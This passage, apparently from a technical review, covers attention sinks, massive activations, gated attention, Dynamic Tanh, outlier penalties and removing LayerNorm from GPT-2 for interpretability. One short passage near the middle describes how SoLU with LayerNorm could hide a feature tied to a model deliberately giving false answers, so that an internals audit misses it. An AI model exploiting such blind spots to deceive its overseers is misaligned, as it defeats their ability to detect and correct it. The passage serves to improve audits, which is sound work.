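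In the earlier example with three tokens, the sink took 98.7 percent of the attention when nothing was relevant and 0.7 percent when the third token was, so the factor was 0.013 in the first case and 0.993 in the second. A gate computed from the token's current vector can produce both values, but a fixed gate can produce only one. A gate computed only from the embedding depends on the word but not its context, which may be why it removed only some of the sinks. A single gate shared by all heads can't turn one head off while leaving another on.

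A gate and a sink still compute different functions. The sink's factor depends on how well the query matches every earlier key, so a head can output almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. The gate depends only on the current token's vector, which contains information about earlier tokens only if previous layers put it there. That vector is probably enough in most cases, since perplexity is equal with either method.

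The equal perplexities rule out a large average increase in loss but not a small one, because Shangwen Sun and colleagues report perplexity to only one decimal place. A step from 10.0 to 10.1 corresponds to about 0.01 in loss, so rounding could hide an increase of 0.006, like the one that clipping at 1,000 caused in the 2B model.

### Gated attention on trillions of tokens

A larger study of gates reached the same conclusion about sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. They tried gates on the queries, keys and values, on the output of each head and on the output of the whole attention block. A gate on the output of each head worked best. These results come from 15B mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens:

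| Gate on the heads' output | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each dimension | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number for each head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative. Qiu, Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with 0.5 + 0.5σ(*x*), so the gate still responded to the input but could at most halve a head's output. Nearly the whole sink remained. We should expect this if a sink lets a head do nothing, because this gate couldn't reduce a head's output to zero.

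The same row also complicates the argument that sinks are harmful. This gate achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity while leaving the sink in place, so gates must help in another way too. Qiu, Wang and colleagues point out that a head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then an output matrix. With no nonlinear step between them, the two act as one matrix of limited rank, and a gate between them makes the map more expressive. A gate placed after the output matrix, where it can't do this, gave a perplexity of 6.017, almost the same as no gate. Normalizing each head's output separately, which adds a nonlinear step but no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

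Little of the gain comes from the extra parameters. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one value per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered it to 5.792.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues then trained 1.7B models on 3.5 trillion tokens, adding gates and narrowing the feed-forward blocks to compensate. Gating lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised scores from 34.2 to 37.8 on the HumanEval programming test and from 59.1 to 59.6 on MMLU. The gains are modest, but the training run was far longer than most in this field, and there is no sign that gating starts to hurt average performance with more data.

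Gates also made training more stable. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and a higher rate can speed up training or make it diverge. When a 48-layer model was trained on 1 trillion tokens at a rate of 0.008, the standard version diverged, but the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.08, slightly better than at a lower rate. In a shorter run, sandwich normalization also kept a 48-layer model from diverging at this rate, but the result was hardly better than the standard model's at half the rate.

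The largest difference appeared on long texts. The researchers trained the 3.5-trillion-token models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models to 128,000 tokens without more training, using YaRN, a method that changes how fast the position encoding rotates. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, the standard model scored 79.5 and the gated model 79.8 at 32,000 tokens before the extension. After the extension, the gated model scored 66.6 at 64,000 tokens and 58.8 at 128,000, while the standard model scored 37.5 and 31.7.

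The standard model had also become much worse at lengths it used to handle. At 32,000 tokens its score fell to 37.9, while the gated model's fell to 72.9. The sinks therefore did no visible harm until the position encoding changed. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suspect that a standard model relies on sinks to adjust its attention, and that the sinks can't adapt to the new rotation without training. This is plausible, since a sink's key has to keep matching queries at every distance. But they don't offer a theoretical explanation, and gates could also help with longer texts for reasons unrelated to sinks. Measuring the standard model's sinks before and after YaRN would be a good test.

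### A constant in the denominator

A learned sink achieves something similar with a single number *b* for each head, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. In a head with *b* = 5 and two real tokens, the two tokens together receive 1.3 percent of the weight if both have a score of 0, and 99.3 percent if one has a score of 10. These are the same factors as in the example with a real sink.

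A learned sink can work where fixed gates fail, even though *b* is also the same for every input. A fixed gate multiplies the head's output by the same amount every time, while a learned sink sets a threshold for the scores, so its effect changes with the input. Like a real sink, it also lets the head stay inactive until a relevant token appears, which an explicit gate doesn't.

Both designs are used in released models. Qiu and colleagues found that real tokens no longer act as attention sinks in GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks. In Qwen3-Next, which has gates, attention sinks are weaker than in Qwen3-235B, and the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers, is 38.5 instead of more than 1,000. Some outliers remain in both models. These releases show that both designs are practical in large models, but we can't isolate the designs' drawbacks or benefits because the models differ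 from their predecessors in many other ways.

### The dispute over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh replaces a normalization layer with a function that treats each entry of the vector separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\,\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Training sets α, γ and β. Tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. With α = 0.5, an entry of 1 becomes 0.46 before the final scaling, whether the entry next to it is 1 or 100. With RMSNorm, a neighbor of 100 would shrink it. Dynamic Tanh thus makes outlier-driven rescaling impossible at these layers, so it should be a good test of whether a model needs that rescaling.

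The two studies that ran this test disagree. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that Dynamic Tanh did not raise perplexity in their 7B model, while Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss of their 2B model from 1.964 to 2.216. Qiu and colleagues report an increase of 0.259, but that is relative to the gated model's loss of 1.957. The increase over the standard model is 0.252, which makes perplexity about 29 percent higher. The same increase would have raised the 7B model's perplexity from 10.1 to 13.0, so rounding can't explain the disagreement.

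| | Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Stated training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Change in loss with Dynamic Tanh | About −0.01 | +0.252 |

The difference in learning rate is the most suspect. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates for Dynamic Tanh, and training converged only at the lowest, 0.0005, so they compared that model with a standard model trained at a rate almost nine times higher. Too low a rate can itself raise the loss considerably. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues cut the rate of their standard model to a quarter, its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of about 0.16 in loss. The low rate could therefore account for much of the 0.252 difference in loss, though the two models are too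 different for an exact estimate.

The 7B comparison doesn't have this problem. Its standard model did about equally well at every learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0012, so the low rate didn't hold it back and make Dynamic Tanh look good by comparison. Dynamic Tanh may be harmless in models that train well at low learning rates but significantly hurt those that benefit from high ones. It would then mainly limit how high a learning rate a model can safely use.

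But the learning rate probably doesn't explain everything. With gated attention, the 2B Dynamic Tanh model could train at the standard model's rate, yet it did best at 0.002, and its loss was still 0.084 above that of the gated RMSNorm model. Adding a second gate after Dynamic Tanh, similar to GatedNorm, reduced the gap to 0.018. Since the higher rate didn't help, some of the gap must have another cause, and the model's inability to rescale is a reasonable candidate.

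Other differences could matter too. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, two of the four people who wrote the 7B study, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Dynamic Tanh, so they may have known better how to tune it. The length of the study's training is also unclear, because it states a budget of 100 billion tokens but lists settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each) that come to only 10 billion. The most useful next experiment would be to train the 2B model with RMSNorm at a learning rate of 0.0005. If its loss also rose to about 2.2, Dynamic Tanh would no longer appear to increase the loss.

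### The case that outliers are artifacts

The best evidence that a model can do without outliers and needs no substitute comes from Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*. They leave the architecture alone and add a penalty to the training loss. If *A* stands for the values that leave a layer, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\cdot\text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

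with τ = 3 and λ = 0.01, and the mean runs over all layers, tokens and dimensions. The fourth power makes the penalty highly selective. Before averaging, a value of 1.5 adds 0.06, while a value of 30 adds 10,000.

Liang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture in 16-bit arithmetic and in FP8, an 8-bit format. The more precise of the two FP8 variants they used can't represent numbers beyond 448, so massive activations overflow.

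| Parameters | 16-bit perplexity, standard | 16-bit perplexity, penalty | 8-bit perplexity, standard | 8-bit perplexity, penalty | Largest activation, standard | Largest activation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 20.04 | 18.68 | 169.81 | 19.26 | 823 | 17 |
| 350 million | 16.77 (collapsed) | 15.18 | 127.34 | 15.64 | 24,563 | 19 |
| 774 million | 14.78 (collapsed) | 13.79 | 178.66 | 13.89 | 32,361 | 18 |
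| 1.6 billion | 13.84 | 12.39 | 93.28 | 12.58 | 32,889 | 19 |
| 7 billion | – | – | 67.12 | 12.02 | – | 20 |

The penalty kept every activation at or below 20 and lowered perplexity at every size. In the smallest model, it lowered perplexity more than a form of replacement that gives each head an extra learned key and value, similar to the learned sink. That replacement lowered perplexity only from 20.04 to 19.79. Training in 8 bits ran 36 percent faster than in 16 bits. The finished models were also easy to compress. Storing the 1.6B model in 8 bits, with a single step size for each whole matrix of weights or activations, raised its perplexity from 12.39 to 13.09, while the standard model's rose from 13.84 to 1,873.

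Training with a penalty that prevents outliers made the language models better, which suggests that they didn't need outliers. But the size of the improvement is hard to trust. The standard 350-million and 774-million-parameter models collapsed during 16-bit training, so their figures come from the best snapshot before that, and the 7B model has no 16-bit baseline. Only the 124-million and 1.6-billion models have a complete baseline, and in those the penalty lowered perplexity by 7 and 10 percent. Gains that large suggest that the standard models were training poorly and that the penalty helped partly by stabilizing training. The more believable evidence comes from five image classifiers, whose baselines all finished training. The penalty barely affected them, changing accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

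Liang and colleagues also argue that outliers do not depend on the meaning of the input. They fed random noise to a trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and activations above 1,000 still appeared in most layers. An untrained copy of the model produced no activations above 10 when given real text. They trace the outliers to weight matrices that line up with each other and with the input. In one image model, the product of the three quantities that measure this alignment predicted a value of 938, or 884 with the nonlinear function included. The actual value was 880.

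These experiments show that outliers come from the trained weights, but not that they are artifacts. If massive activations supply the model with a constant, they should appear on any input, including noise, so the noise test can't distinguish a useful constant from a useless by-product. It can refute theories that tie outliers to particular words.

The largest activation is also an incomplete measure of success, because RMSNorm and LayerNorm give practically the same output when every entry of a vector shrinks by the same factor. A peak of 20 among entries of 0.02 dominates a vector as much as a peak of 1,000 among entries of 1. A model trained with the penalty could therefore in principle keep some outlier-driven rescaling with smaller activations.

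Clipping at 100 made one model diverge, even though others trained well with peaks below 20. One likely reason is that an ordinary clipping function passes back no gradient for values beyond the limit, so training gets no signal to reduce them. The penalty's gradient grows with the cube of the value, so it pushes hardest on the largest values. The models also differ, since GPT-2 has query biases and learned position vectors, which give it other ways to form a sink. Adding the penalty to the 2B model of Qiu and colleagues, with and without gates, would show whether clipping failed because outliers are needed or because it is a crude way to remove them.

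*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) had already used a penalty of this kind, on heavy-tailed outputs, together with learned clipping limits. Its 1B-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens, was competitive in 4 bits with a 16-bit baseline.

### A longer test without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, attribute outliers more to the training method than to the architecture. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's update separately, which can favor individual dimensions and let them grow. Park and colleagues instead use Muon for most of the model. Muon breaks the gradient of a whole weight matrix into directions and strengths, *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and applies roughly *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

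They also give RMSNorm one learned weight instead of one for each dimension, and add a learned matrix next to the embeddings that spreads large values over many dimensions. All three changes were necessary. Park and colleagues measure outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme. Unlike the largest activation, it doesn't change when all the values shrink together. Excess kurtosis was 1,575 with Muon alone, and at least 67 with Muon and only one of the other two changes.

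They trained 1.4B models on up to 1 trillion tokens:

| Measure | Adam | Outlier-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis after 100 billion tokens | 1,818.56 | 0.04 |
| Average of ten benchmarks after 100 billion tokens | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Average of ten benchmarks after 1 trillion tokens | 45.9 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K math problems after 1 trillion tokens | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Average in 4 bits after 1 trillion tokens | 26.5 | 35.7 |

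After 100 billion tokens, the outlier-free model performed no worse than the comparison model. After 1 trillion, it was 1.5 points behind and scored lower on nine of the ten benchmarks, with the largest drop on math problems. Most of the experiments that find no loss in performance stop at around 100 billion tokens, so they could have missed a gap that opens later. But the two models also had different optimizers, learning rates and normalization weights, any of which could have caused the gap. Finding out would require a Muon model that keeps its outliers and is trained for just as long.

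In 4 bits with simple rounding, the outlier-free model does far better than the Adam model, which falls to roughly the level of guessing on many tests. Better quantization methods close most of this gap. With SpinQuant, which rotates the vectors to spread out outliers, the Adam model's 4-bit perplexity was 14.9, compared with 13.7 for the outlier-free model. The outlier-free model is 1.5 points behind at full precision, so the better choice depends on how the model will run.

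Park and colleagues' model also kept its attention sinks. In the Adam model, most ordinary tokens had strongly negative attention scores, so the sink token received nearly all the weight. In the outlier-free model, the scores were more balanced, and the queries and keys of sink heads spread their large values over many dimensions. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head can form a sink either way. The strongest evidence that outliers are artifacts therefore applies to massive activations and residual sinks, not to attention sinks. The designs that came closest to removing attention sinks gave each head another way to add almost nothing to the output.

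## Does the model rebuild what was removed?

When an attention sink or an outlier disappears, its function may disappear too, or another part of the network may take it over. The GPT-2 study by Ran-Milo and colleagues gives a reason to expect the second outcome. GPT-2's sink depends on a query bias, but a model without one could use an entry of the residual stream that is the same for every token. The query matrix would turn this entry into a constant vector added to every query, just as a bias does. They warn that training could in this way get around many designs meant to prevent sinks.

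### A separate channel for the answer

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests one explanation for massive activations. The residual stream holds both intermediate results and the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Every block changes this stream, so massive activations might be a makeshift way to keep something in it stable. If so, a model with a protected place for the prediction vector shouldn't develop them there.

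Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, gives each token two streams. The deliberation stream *D* starts as the token's embedding, and the commitment stream *C* starts at zero. Each attention or feed-forward block works in three steps:

1. The block reads *D* plus a small, learned amount of *C*, after RMSNorm.
2. It erases some of what *D* contains along one learned direction, then adds its own output. Learned gates set both amounts.
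3. It adds a copy of the new *D* to *C*, after passing the copy through a learned map *P* and multiplying it by a gate *c* between 0 and 1:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + c\,P(D_{\text{new}})$$

Blocks can add to *C* but can't erase it directly. The gate *c* starts out mostly closed in early layers and more open in later ones. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions from *C* alone. With one setting of the gates, the design is equivalent to a standard transformer.

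Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters on educational web text. The four versions were a standard transformer, one with QKNorm, a Ledger model with a light penalty on adding to *C*, and a Ledger model with a penalty six times as strong, which Vemula trained only at the larger size. At 290 million parameters, all four had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7.

To measure outliers, Vemula averaged the absolute value of each dimension over all tokens and divided the largest average by the median. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same dimension is the top outlier. First-token concentration is that dimension's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens, so a value of 1 means that the first token is nothing special. These are the results at 290 million parameters:

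| Stream | Top dimension | Persistence | Largest average / median | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 828 | 92% | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| QKNorm | 550 | 50% | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, *C* | 22 | 58% | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger with stronger penalty, *C* | 22 | 96% | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Ledger, *D* | 22 | 50% | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream developed an outlier that was much larger at the first token than elsewhere. The same happened in a model with 160 million parameters, where the concentration was 3.04. A stronger penalty made the outlier more concentrated and more persistent, though slightly smaller relative to the median. Vemula concludes that training rebuilds massive activations in whichever stream the model decodes from, so they probably serve a function.

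### Rebuilt or merely copied?

A simpler explanation is that *C* inherits the outlier from *D*. *C* is a sum of copies of *D*, the map *P* starts out as the identity, and both streams have their outlier in dimension 22. Copying could also explain part of the penalty's effect. If the model adds to *C* in fewer layers, *C* and its top dimension stay the same in between. A Ledger model with QKNorm could test this. If *D* then had no first-token outlier but *C* still developed one, copying could not be the cause.

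The standard model is also a poor example of what Vemula wants to explain. Its concentration of 1.01 means its outlier is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, which makes the outlier a residual sink, not a massive activation. So the Ledger model developed something its baseline lacked, rather than rebuilding something its baseline had.

Undertraining may be part of the reason. The 290-million-parameter models have a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 160-million-parameter models' 41 or so, although larger models normally predict better. Vemula reports training to convergence, but this gap suggests that the larger models were trained too briefly or with poor settings. Since sinks and massive activations take time to form, results at either size are weak evidence about mature models with billions of parameters.

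The QKNorm result supports the opposite conclusion. That model's top dimension was much smaller at the first token than elsewhere, yet its perplexity was in the same narrow range. Vemula argues that earlier work reduced only the size of outliers, not their structure, but QKNorm removed the structure too. We can't rule out a small increase in perplexity, because the range from 55.4 to 57.7 corresponds to about 0.04 in loss and Vemula trained each version only once. Still, these results don't show that a first-token outlier is necessary.

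Even a genuine rebuild would be evidence against only the scratchpad explanation. Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute massive activations to the placement of normalization layers, and Ledger Residuals keeps an RMSNorm step before every block. If they are right, massive activations should reappear in this design.

### When one pattern goes and another stays

Other experiments removed one pattern and left a different one in place. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks, still has residual sinks. Gates weaken the attention sinks in Qwen3-Next, but dimension 1572 is consistently larger than all the others across tokens. These residual sinks need not be replacements for the attention sinks, because they act through RMSNorm, which both models keep, while learned sinks and gated attention give a head an alternative to sinks in the softmax. In a smaller experiment, replacing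 softmax attention with linear attention lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 510 and eliminated massive activations, but residual sinks remained.

Whether GPT-OSS has lost its attention sinks depends on the layer. Some of its layers use full attention, and others let each token attend only to nearby tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that in the second kind, later tokens can't attend to the first token, so zero attention to it doesn't show that the sink has gone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention to the first token in the 20-billion-parameter version rises and falls from layer to layer, and is most noticeable in the middle of the model. Qiu and colleagues' averages over all layers could hide such a sink, just as they could hide massive activations.

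Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried to remove sinks by adding 1 to the softmax denominator. This off-by-one softmax is a learned sink with its constant fixed at *b* = 0. They combined it with OrthoAdam, a version of the Adam optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing each update and then rotates the update back, so that it doesn't favor individual dimensions. These are the results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, with the largest values averaged over layers:

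| Change | Perplexity | First token gets the most attention | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 53% of cases | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 22.7 | 2% | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 22.8 | 2% | 318 | 262 |

In Kaul and colleagues' experiments, the off-by-one softmax reduced the largest value at the first token by a factor of six, to about the same level as at other tokens, where it had almost no effect. The outliers that remained were mainly residual sinks. Vemula cites this work as showing that the off-by-one softmax removes sinks but leaves massive activations in place, which is only partly true. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated, which fits residual sinks much better than massive activations.

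Sinks can also persist without large activations. Peng and colleagues used a method called force-sink masking and got more sinks at the first position than in their baseline, even though the model's internal vectors were much shorter.

In other cases, the sink moved to another position. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, the fifth token became the sink instead of the first. Su and colleagues describe a similar shift in the work of Gu and colleagues, where the sink moved from the first token to a learned key that belongs to no token.

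### Outliers that move into weights or other directions

Qiu and colleagues moved residual sinks into the weights deliberately. Their PreAffine method is the learned multiplier before RMSNorm that later did badly in 4-bit quantization:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

If λ is 7 in some dimension, an entry of 14 becomes 98 before normalization. In the 2B model with gated attention, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640. In the 24B model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and the persistent outlier in dimension 304 disappeared.

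The way outliers changed during training also suggests relocation. In the 24B model with PreAffine, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then quickly shrank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the multipliers were too small at first, so the model relied on large activations until the multipliers had grown. With GatedNorm, there was no early surge.

Outliers can also seem to disappear when they are spread over many dimensions. For example, rotating the vector (100, 0, 0, 0) can give (50, 50, 50, 50), which has the same length but halves the largest entry. In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, an outlier of 7,018 spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would put about 253 in each. The largest value with both changes was 318, which is above 253, so the first token's vector could be as long as before.

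The evidence of removal is stronger in their 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the two changes lowered the largest value at the first token from 56,798 to 182. Even if all 2,048 entries were 182, the vector's length would be only about 8,200, so it must have shrunk by at least 85 percent. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard model.

This success also depended on Kaul and colleagues giving RMSNorm a single learned weight for all dimensions. In a shorter experiment with 130-million-parameter models, they measured outliers by kurtosis, which on their scale is 3 for a normal distribution. With both main changes in place, kurtosis was 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single weight and 380.9 when it had a separate weight for each dimension, while perplexity was almost the same. This is consistent with outlier-driven rescaling, which depends on the outlier having its own small weight.

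### Features hidden in small activations

An earlier attempt to make language models more interpretable may have hidden part of what it was meant to reveal. The entries of a feed-forward block's intermediate vector, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with a new activation function:

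$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Large values suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only about as well as standard ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU fixed this, bringing the loss mostly within 0.01 of the standard model's at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters.

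Neurons in SoLU models still looked more interpretable than those in standard models when examined before the added LayerNorm. In a blinded test, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that explained most of its strongest activations. They found one for about 60 percent of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with about 35 percent in standard models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

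But LayerNorm can undo the suppression. Suppose a feature sets half of 100 neurons to 1 and the other half to −1. SoLU shrinks these values to about 0.018 and −0.002. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which restores them to 1 and −1. In general, the denominator of the softmax has no effect on what later layers receive:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LayerNorm}(x \odot e^{x})$$

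Anyone who looked only at the values before LayerNorm would see almost nothing, while the next layers would receive the feature at full strength.

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens in practice. In an informal, unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The recovery in performance is also suggestive, but LayerNorm may also have made training easier, which is why they had added it.

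### How to tell removal from relocation

Researchers need to check whether the pattern persists in another form, as well as whether the original has disappeared. For PreAffine, this means measuring λ ⊙ *x*, the vector that RMSNorm receives. For OrthoAdam, it means measuring the largest share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along any single direction, because rotating the vectors doesn't change that share.

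An ablation can then test whether the model uses the suspected new location. For example, researchers could reset the largest multiplier in a trained PreAffine model to 1 and compare the damage with the effect of resetting other multipliers. If resetting the largest one did much more damage, that would suggest the outlier's function had moved there.

To find out whether the function is necessary, researchers would have to train models with the old route blocked, with the new route blocked, and with both blocked. If the loss rises only when both are blocked, each route can substitute for the other. The experiments that clipped the residual stream with and without gated attention come close to this design. If a model performs just as well with every known route blocked, the function is probably unnecessary, although the model may have learned an unknown route.

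Relocation can help or hinder people who inspect a model's internals for safety. A learned sink replaces a pattern spread over tokens and layers with one number per head, which is easy to find and change. SoLU with LayerNorm may instead make features harder to find. For example, an auditor might look for a feature that is active when a model is about to give a deliberately false answer, see only tiny values before LayerNorm, and conclude that the feature is absent. Later layers would still receive it at full strength. Elhage and colleagues warn of this false sense of understanding.

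The risk is greater when designers use the same measure both to make a model interpretable and to check whether they succeeded. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when researchers optimize a model to make those activations look clean. An audit of such a model should therefore also examine weak activations and the values that later layers receive.

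## What did GPT-2 lose when its normalization layers were removed?

GPT-2 lost very little of its ability to predict ordinary text, but it lost a mechanism that lowers its confidence, and the largest version failed badly on three of 10,000 texts. Removing the normalization layers is the best-documented case of researchers removing a component to make a language model easier to interpret. Heimersheim (2024) first did this to GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes, up to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

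### Why normalization gets in the way

GPT-2's unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary. Without normalization, an analyst could use a method called direct logit attribution, multiplying one attention head's contribution by this matrix to see exactly how much the head raised or lowered each score.

The final normalization layer makes direct logit attribution inexact. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), one head supplied (3, 0) of it, and a token's score equals the second entry after normalization. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Direct logit attribution treats the divisor as fixed, so it assigns the head no effect on the score. But without the head, the vector would be (0, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0, 1.41), so the head lowered the score by 0.28.

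The same difficulty arises before every block, which makes it hard to divide a model into separate circuits. Researchers usually handle this by treating the divisors as constant. Heimersheim adds that nobody knew whether normalization performed an important computation that this approximation would hide.

### Replacing the layers one at a time

LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, then applies learned weights γ and adds learned constants β. Only the division is a problem, because σ differs from token to token. Both studies replaced it with a constant, the average standard deviation:

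$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

The remaining operation is linear, so it can merge with the next weight matrix. Dynamic Tanh instead replaces normalization with another nonlinear function, which would leave attribution inexact.

When all the divisors in GPT-2 Small were made constant at once, its loss became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. Heimersheim therefore changed one layer at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The loss jumped after a removal and then recovered as the remaining weights adapted. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

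Baroni and colleagues removed normalization in a similar order, first before each feed-forward block, then for the queries and keys, then for the values, and finally before the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 XL, they made 145 removals between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run.

The first token was an obstacle because its vector is much larger than the others, so a divisor that suits ordinary tokens is too small for it. Heimersheim gave it a separate constant and withdrew this exception near the end. When Baroni and colleagues tried the same, withdrawing the exception almost always caused a spike in loss from which the model did not recover, as they explain in a post with the same title as their paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They added an auxiliary loss instead:

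$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\cdot\text{mean}\big[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

The mean covers all tokens *t*, but the target σ̂ is the average over ordinary tokens, which exclude the first token and the end-of-text marker. The penalty therefore pulls the first token's standard deviation toward those of ordinary tokens without pulling theirs toward it. If ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 10 and the first token has 80, the first token contributes (80 − 10)² = 4,900 before averaging. Baroni and colleagues applied the penalty only at the final normalization layer.

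### The first token afterward

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 around layer 3. After LayerNorm was removed, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to the lengths for other tokens. The auxiliary loss can't fully explain this change, because Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without that loss. A more likely reason is that LayerNorm had rescaled each vector before the next block used it, so its length didn't affect that block. With a constant divisor, a vector seven times too long is still seven times too long when it reaches the next block, so fine-tuning is likely to shrink it.

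GPT-2 kept most of its attention sinks without normalization layers. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Sinks also outlasted massive activations in the 7B models with sandwich normalization. GPT-2's sink depends on query biases and a position signal, and neither requires a vector with a very large norm. The comparison is with the original model, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the drop.

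The modified models can't use outlier-driven rescaling, because their divisor is constant. They still predict text nearly as well as before, so a trained GPT-2 can largely do without this rescaling. But the models had normalization throughout their original training, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have learned as well without it.

### What interpretability gained

To measure the gain, Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They found the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the normalization. Across 1,000 texts, the average error was 49 percent of the average effect in the original model and 58 percent in a control copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalization intact. The error was zero in the model without normalization.

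It had to be zero. If *r* is the final vector, *c* is the head's output and *W* is the unembedding matrix, then with a constant divisor

$$\frac{W r}{\bar\sigma}-\frac{W(r-c)}{\bar\sigma}=\frac{W c}{\bar\sigma}$$

and the right-hand side is what direct logit attribution computes. (Subtracting the mean is also linear, so it doesn't affect the argument.) The more informative result is the 49 percent, which shows how far off the method is in an ordinary GPT-2.

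Exact attribution covers only the direct path from a head to the output. To measure effects that pass through later layers, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to approximate many such effects at once. Many researchers blamed normalization for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts that a model should complete with the correct one of two names. Removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Most of the error must come from other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the feed-forward blocks.

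Removal can also make stricter analysis possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a GPT-2-sized model whose circuits can be verified by a solver, a program that checks logical statements. It reports that the loss rose by only 0.0087 after all 25 normalization layers were removed. But the removal involved 5,000 further training steps, and the comparison is with the model before those steps, so the extra training may have offset some of the damage.

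### The cost in average loss

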